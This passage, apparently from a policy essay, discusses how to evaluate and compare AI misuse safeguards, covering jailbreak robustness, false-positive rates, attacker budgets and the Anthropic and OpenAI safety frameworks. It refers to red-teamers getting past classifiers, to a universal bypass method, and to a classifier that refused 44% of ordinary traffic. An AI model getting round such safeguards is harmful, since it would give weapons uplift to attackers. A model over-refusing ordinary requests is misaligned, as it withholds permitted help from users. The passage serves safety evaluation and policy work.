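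Comparing two safeguards takes fewer guesses than estimating the absolute uplift of one. The number of attempts and the harm per success multiply both safeguards' uplift equally, so they can't change which is lower. In the example, the second safeguard has two and a half times the uplift of the first whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. The distribution of attackers' patience can change the comparison, but a developer can try several distributions. If the same safeguard has the lower uplift under all of them, it doesn't matter much which distribution is right.

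### What developers' frameworks require

The companies' own rules are closer to the risk argument than to a ranking. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument will probably need to include a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get around the safeguards for long. For models that could help with new kinds of weapons, the argument must also hold for teams with millions of dollars. The policy doesn't specify a detection rate, an FPR or an attack budget.

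Anthropic has made a more specific commitment for its own models, that their classifiers must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. But the company tested several versions of those, and the one that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Because the commitment is a comparison, it isn't clear what a new classifier would have to match without a stated false-positive rate and attacker budget, which the malware rules would supply.

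The company must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it discusses how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. An outside review is required if a report covers models that pass the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version and comment publicly, which is useful but isn't the same as rerunning the tests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review of any report, but that review may stay private.

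OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's staff must write a Safeguards Report that matches each route to severe harm with safeguards and describes how well they work. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

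OpenAI's published results go somewhat beyond what its framework requires. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from production traffic and human red-teaming, and reported that the model improved on both unsafe answers and needless refusals. A stricter threshold can't explain a drop in both errors. The jailbreak figures of 59% and 91.5% are harder to interpret, because OpenAI's summary doesn't report a rate of needless refusals alongside them or show how they change with the attacker's effort.

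### Three ways to use the result

The case for making the malware practice the standard is strongest where companies judge their own safeguards. Words like "strong" and "sufficiently" leave the decision to people who want to release the model. A required detection rate at a fixed FPR and attacker budget would be much harder to argue away. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and the right ones depend on the harm, the other layers of defense and the attackers. A company could also meet the standard with a classifier that stops 99% of attacks and still be vulnerable to one method that works for every harmful request.

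GovAI's report on biological misuse takes the more selective approach. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks, publish their FPRs on harmless prompts, and standardise how they report the difficulty of bypassing a safeguard. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends testing with clear product specifications and realistic attackers. Neither proposal requires a single ranking. The selective approach would fix much of what is wrong with published results, with little effort and without committing anyone to a particular threshold. However, it wouldn't show whether a model with those results is safe enough to release.

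Treating the test as one input to a risk argument addresses that question, and it can take account of bans, patches and rare catastrophes. But a developer can reach almost any answer by adjusting guesses about how many attackers there will be and how long they'll persist. A published budget curve limits this freedom because it makes at least one input a measurement that others can challenge.

The best approach depends on the decision. A company choosing between two classifiers for one product can rely almost entirely on the test, because both would face the same traffic and work with the same other layers, and the most doubtful numbers in the risk estimate cancel out. If one classifier does better against whole projects at every budget a real attacker might have, the company should normally use it. A buyer comparing two companies' products doesn't have these advantages and needs comparable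 reports more than a ranking. A good test result can't be enough to decide to release a dangerous model, because it doesn't show how much harm the remaining attackers could do.

A bad result deserves more authority than a good one. If the unguarded model could help a novice build a weapon, and a red-teamer with a novice's resources gets answers for the whole project in an afternoon, the developer shouldn't be able to justify the release by estimating that few people will try.
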